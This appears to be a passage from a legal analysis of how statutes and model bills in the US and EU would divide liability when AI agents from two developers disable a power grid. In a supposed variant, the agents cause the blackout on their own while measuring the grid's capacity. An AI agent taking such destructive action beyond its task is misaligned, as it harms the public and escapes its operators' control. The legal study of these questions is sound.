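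This would barely change the four-party case, because the misuser ordered the attack and nobody needs to blame the agents. The California Legislature also preserved a defendant's right to offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's comparative fault. Developer A could still argue that B's team would have disabled the grid anyway, and ask the jury to assign most of the responsibility to the misuser.

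The statute matters more in the version with no misuser, where the agents disabled the grid while trying to measure its spare capacity. A could not avoid liability by arguing that the agents had acted on their own. The victims would still have to prove that A was careless and that its carelessness was a cause of the harm.

Colorado has gone further and enacted a rule that divides liability between developers and deployers, but only for unlawful discrimination. Governor Jared Polis approved the law, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026). The law covers automated systems that influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. As Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* explains, each party is liable in proportion to its fault, and the developer owes nothing if the deployer used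 the system in a way the developer did not intend. The law does not add joint and several liability. A similar rule for attacks on infrastructure would leave victims to bear most of the misuser's share of the damages.

### The European rule on several operators

The EU Directive treats software as a product. The victim does not have to prove carelessness, but must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given its reasonably foreseeable use.

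In the four-party case, A and B would be manufacturers. C would also be a manufacturer if it had built the agents into its own product, with the two models as components, but a distributor if it had only passed the models on. A distributor is liable only if the victim cannot identify a responsible company in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. The misuser falls outside the Directive but remains liable under national law.

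Under Article 12, companies liable for the same damage "can be held liable jointly and severally". Article 13 adds that a third party's act or omission that also caused the damage does not reduce a company's liability. Together, these rules would stop A from deducting the misuser's 40% from what it owed the victims. The American Law Institute's rule on deliberate wrongdoers has a similar effect, but only for a defendant who failed to guard against the specific risk of a deliberate wrong. Article 13 has no such condition and covers careless third parties as well as criminals. A's best argument in Europe would therefore be that its model was not defective.

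The Directive covers a narrower range of losses than American tort law. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or data, and the losses that result from these. The Directive also excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, so a family could claim for the contents of its freezer but a shop could not. If $2 billion of the $10 billion loss qualified, victims could collect that part in full from either A or B, but recovery of the other $8 billion would depend on each country's ordinary law.

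The articles do not settle whether two defects both count as causes when each was enough on its own. Article 13 applies only once the defect is one of the causes. Under Article 10, a court must presume the causal link if the damage is typical of the defect, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the link is likely. But A may rebut the presumption, and could try to do so by pointing to B's team. A national court that relied on the but-for test alone might accept that argument, while one that applied the NESS test would not.

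The Directive also leaves the final division to national law. After paying a victim, A could seek recourse from B, and from C if C was liable, but the size of each share could differ between countries. Under one special rule, a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product cannot recover from that company if the manufacturer waived that right by contract. If A were a small start-up and C had agreed to such a waiver, C would have to bear A's share.

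With fewer than four months left before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three member states that had put the Directive into national law (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft legislation. The new rules cover only products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. They exclude free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so the victims could not use them against a developer that had published its model's weights on that basis.

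### The federal bill and the missing deployer

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would make developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken express warranty. They would also be strictly liable for a product that was unreasonably dangerous when used or misused in a foreseeable way. The misuse provision would help the blackout victims, because A and B would struggle to argue that an attack on infrastructure was unforeseeable.

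C would fare much better, because the bill makes a deployer liable only if it substantially modifies the system, or if it intentionally misuses it and that misuse is "the proximate cause" of the harm. C did neither when it failed to check its customers. If the developers were before the court and able to pay, the judge would have to dismiss C from the case if C asked. If a developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, C could be liable to the same extent as that developer. The victims could probably still sue C for negligence under state law, which the bill overrides only where the two conflict.

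The misuser would count as a deployer, because the bill's definition includes anyone who uses a system. When a developer and a deployer are both liable, each is jointly and severally liable for "the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". These words are hard to apply to an indivisible injury. If each party caused the entire blackout, each party's portion is the whole $10 billion, and the victims would lose none of the misuser's share. If "portion" means a percentage of responsibility, the rule is really several liability. On the earlier figures, A and B would then pay $4 billion between them, and the victims would lose the misuser's entire share.

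The phrase "a proximate cause" is also risky in a federal statute because the Supreme Court prefers but-for causation. A and B could not be sure of escaping liability, because the Court did not decide in *Burrage* how to treat a cause that was sufficient by itself. But if three developers each supplied a team and disabling the grid required any two of the teams, none of the three developers would count as a cause under *Burrage*'s reasoning.

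The website PolicyRisk still listed the bill as "Introduced" at the end of August 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

Other federal proposals are at an even earlier stage. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported in October that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Most of the blackout victims would be third parties, since they would never have dealt with A or B. A bipartisan group of senators has also called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

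### A shield in Illinois

SB 3444 took the opposite approach. Senator Bill Cunningham filed it in February 2026. It would have protected the developer of a large model from liability for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, the developer had to meet three conditions:

- It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
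- It published a safety and security protocol and followed it before releasing the model.
- It published a transparency report when it released the model.

A developer could skip the two documents if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated.

The phrase "caused or materially enabled" is wider than "caused" alone and would probably cover both A's model and B's, since a model can materially enable an attack that would have happened without it. The wider wording would have extended the liability shield to more defendants, whereas in most statutes wider causal wording exposes more defendants to liability.

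Carelessly leaving out a safeguard is not necessarily reckless, so A and B could have qualified. The victims would then have collected only C's $0.5 billion, since the bill did not protect C, which trained no model. But it is doubtful that the shield would have covered this attack. Apart from harm involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, it covered only criminal-type conduct by a model "with no meaningful human intervention". The victims would have had to stress how much the misuser directed the attack, and A and B how independently the agents carried it out, which is the reverse of what each side would usually argue. The shield would have applied most clearly to an attack with no misuser, which would also have left the victims with the fewest other people to sue.

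OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026 (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). It argued that the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology, and it hoped that state laws would inform a national framework. Anthropic opposed the bill. Its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, said that transparency legislation should make companies accountable, not give them "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

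Two law professors also criticized the bill. Anat Lior told Munis that the law does not typically require intent or recklessness to hold companies liable for highly dangerous activities. Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because it would give developers almost complete protection in return for meeting a very weak requirement.

In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that the company did not support the liability shield. According to a report reproduced in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), she said that OpenAI had backed the bill as a step towards consistent safety standards, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence about the shield for approval.

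That explanation fits poorly with the bill's text. The bill made publishing a protocol and a report a condition of the shield, not a separate duty, so without the shield it would have required almost nothing.

SB 3444 never left committee. The Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the bill's official status page, the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Model Safety* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed another bill, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July. The law requires leading developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to undergo independent audits. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that these risks include incidents to which a model "materially contributes".

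SB 315 does not divide damages among the companies, so the blackout victims would still have to rely on ordinary tort law. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce SB 315, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later.

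### Two model bills with different defendants

The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that developers control the design and testing of their models but use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that cannot fix the models. Both of its model bills would void contracts that make other companies cover a developer's liability under the bill. In the four-party case, this would save A and B's customers little, because C has only $0.5 billion, but it would matter to a deployer with more money.

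The first bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would treat large AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers. If a defective model caused harm, all developers, distributors and deployers in its "value chain" would be jointly and severally liable, to the extent that their conduct was a proximate cause. The bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses a model or makes it available, so both C and the misuser qualify. The victims could collect the full $10 billion from A or B.

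They could also collect whatever C had. This fits poorly with the Institute's complaint, because a solvent deployer with a small share might have to pay for the entire blackout and then seek contribution from the developers.

A developer stops being the manufacturer only if it proves that someone else substantially altered the model in a way the developer could not reasonably foresee, and that the alteration was "the proximate cause" of the harm. If A had published the model's weights and the misuser had removed the safeguards, A would probably remain liable, because the exception does not cover changes that A should have known the release would allow.

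The bill also requires developers to keep safety records for six years. If A failed to produce them, a court could infer that A's model was defective, but not that the attacking team had used it rather than B's.

The ARCH Act would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, including significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Tsalidis (2026) argues in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* that a single failure could do more damage than any victim, deployer or insurer can absorb. The Future of Life Institute adds that victims cannot prove negligence when only a few laboratories have access to the evidence.

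Under this bill, the two developers, A and B, would owe the whole $10 billion, and the victims would not have to show that either had left out a safeguard. Neither C nor the misuser would be liable under the bill, but the victims could still sue both under other laws and might collect C's $0.5 billion that way.

A developer that publishes its weights would be strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm that occurs within five years of the release. The general rule for other releases is not limited to foreseeable catastrophic harm or to five years. If a court decided that the five-year rule replaced the general one, publishing weights would reduce a developer's liability, even though nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are published. The drafters could prevent this by stating that both rules apply.

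Both bills go further on autonomy than California's AB 316, which still allows evidence about foreseeability. They bar the defence that a model acted "unexpectedly". Under the first bill, however, a defendant might raise the same argument about "proximate cause", where foreseeability usually matters.

### Whether the wording fits two sufficient causes

The first bill does not define "proximate cause", the older term for scope of liability, and the term includes no test for factual cause. So courts would have to use their state's existing test to decide whether A's missing safeguard was a factual cause. A and B would both be liable in a state that follows section 27 of the Third Restatement, but neither would be liable if a court required but-for causation.

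Strict liability does not solve this problem either. The ARCH Act removes the need to prove carelessness, but the victims must still show that the harm was "caused by" a model. A court that applied only the but-for test could conclude that neither model caused it.

The first bill also defines a value chain separately for each model, so A and B would belong to the same chain only if, for example, B had built its model from A's. If the victims collected $10 billion from A, the bill would let A seek contribution from C and the misuser but not from B. Unless the state's ordinary contribution law allowed a claim against B, A would bear $9.5 billion, compared with $5.94 billion under joint liability with reallocation. The ARCH Act avoids this problem by allowing claims against "other responsible developers".

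Both bills divide the final cost by "proportionate causal contribution". In the first, courts must consider each defendant's causal role, its part in creating the defect, its access to information about the risks, and its closeness to the harm. The second lists each defendant's causal contributions to the model's capabilities and deployment, and its closeness to the harm. Neither list mentions intent, so a court would have no explicit instruction to make the misuser pay more than a careless company.

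The phrase also doesn't supply a formula. If a court compared all four parties in the blackout, A would owe $0.83 billion under the Shapley value, $1.67 billion under degrees of responsibility, and $2.5 billion if each cause counted equally. A court could describe any of these amounts as proportionate to causal contribution. Wright would object to the phrase itself, because he denies that causation comes in degrees.

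The ARCH Act is easier to apply to the original case because it divides the cost only between A and B, whose causal roles are identical. Each would pay $5 billion, even though the jury thought A more at fault. The phrase becomes ambiguous again when the developers' roles differ. Suppose A's team could disable the grid alone, while B's team and a third developer's could do it only together, and all three attacked at once. A would pay about $6.67 billion under the Shapley value, but each developer would pay about $3.33 billion if the cost were divided by degree of responsibility.

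A legislature could fix the causal problem in either bill by adding one sentence that adopts the NESS test for both conduct and models. That would cover both A and B, and also three developers when any two of their teams were enough to cause the harm. The first bill would also need to allow contribution between developers of different models that caused the same harm. Lawmakers would still have to choose how to calculate the shares.
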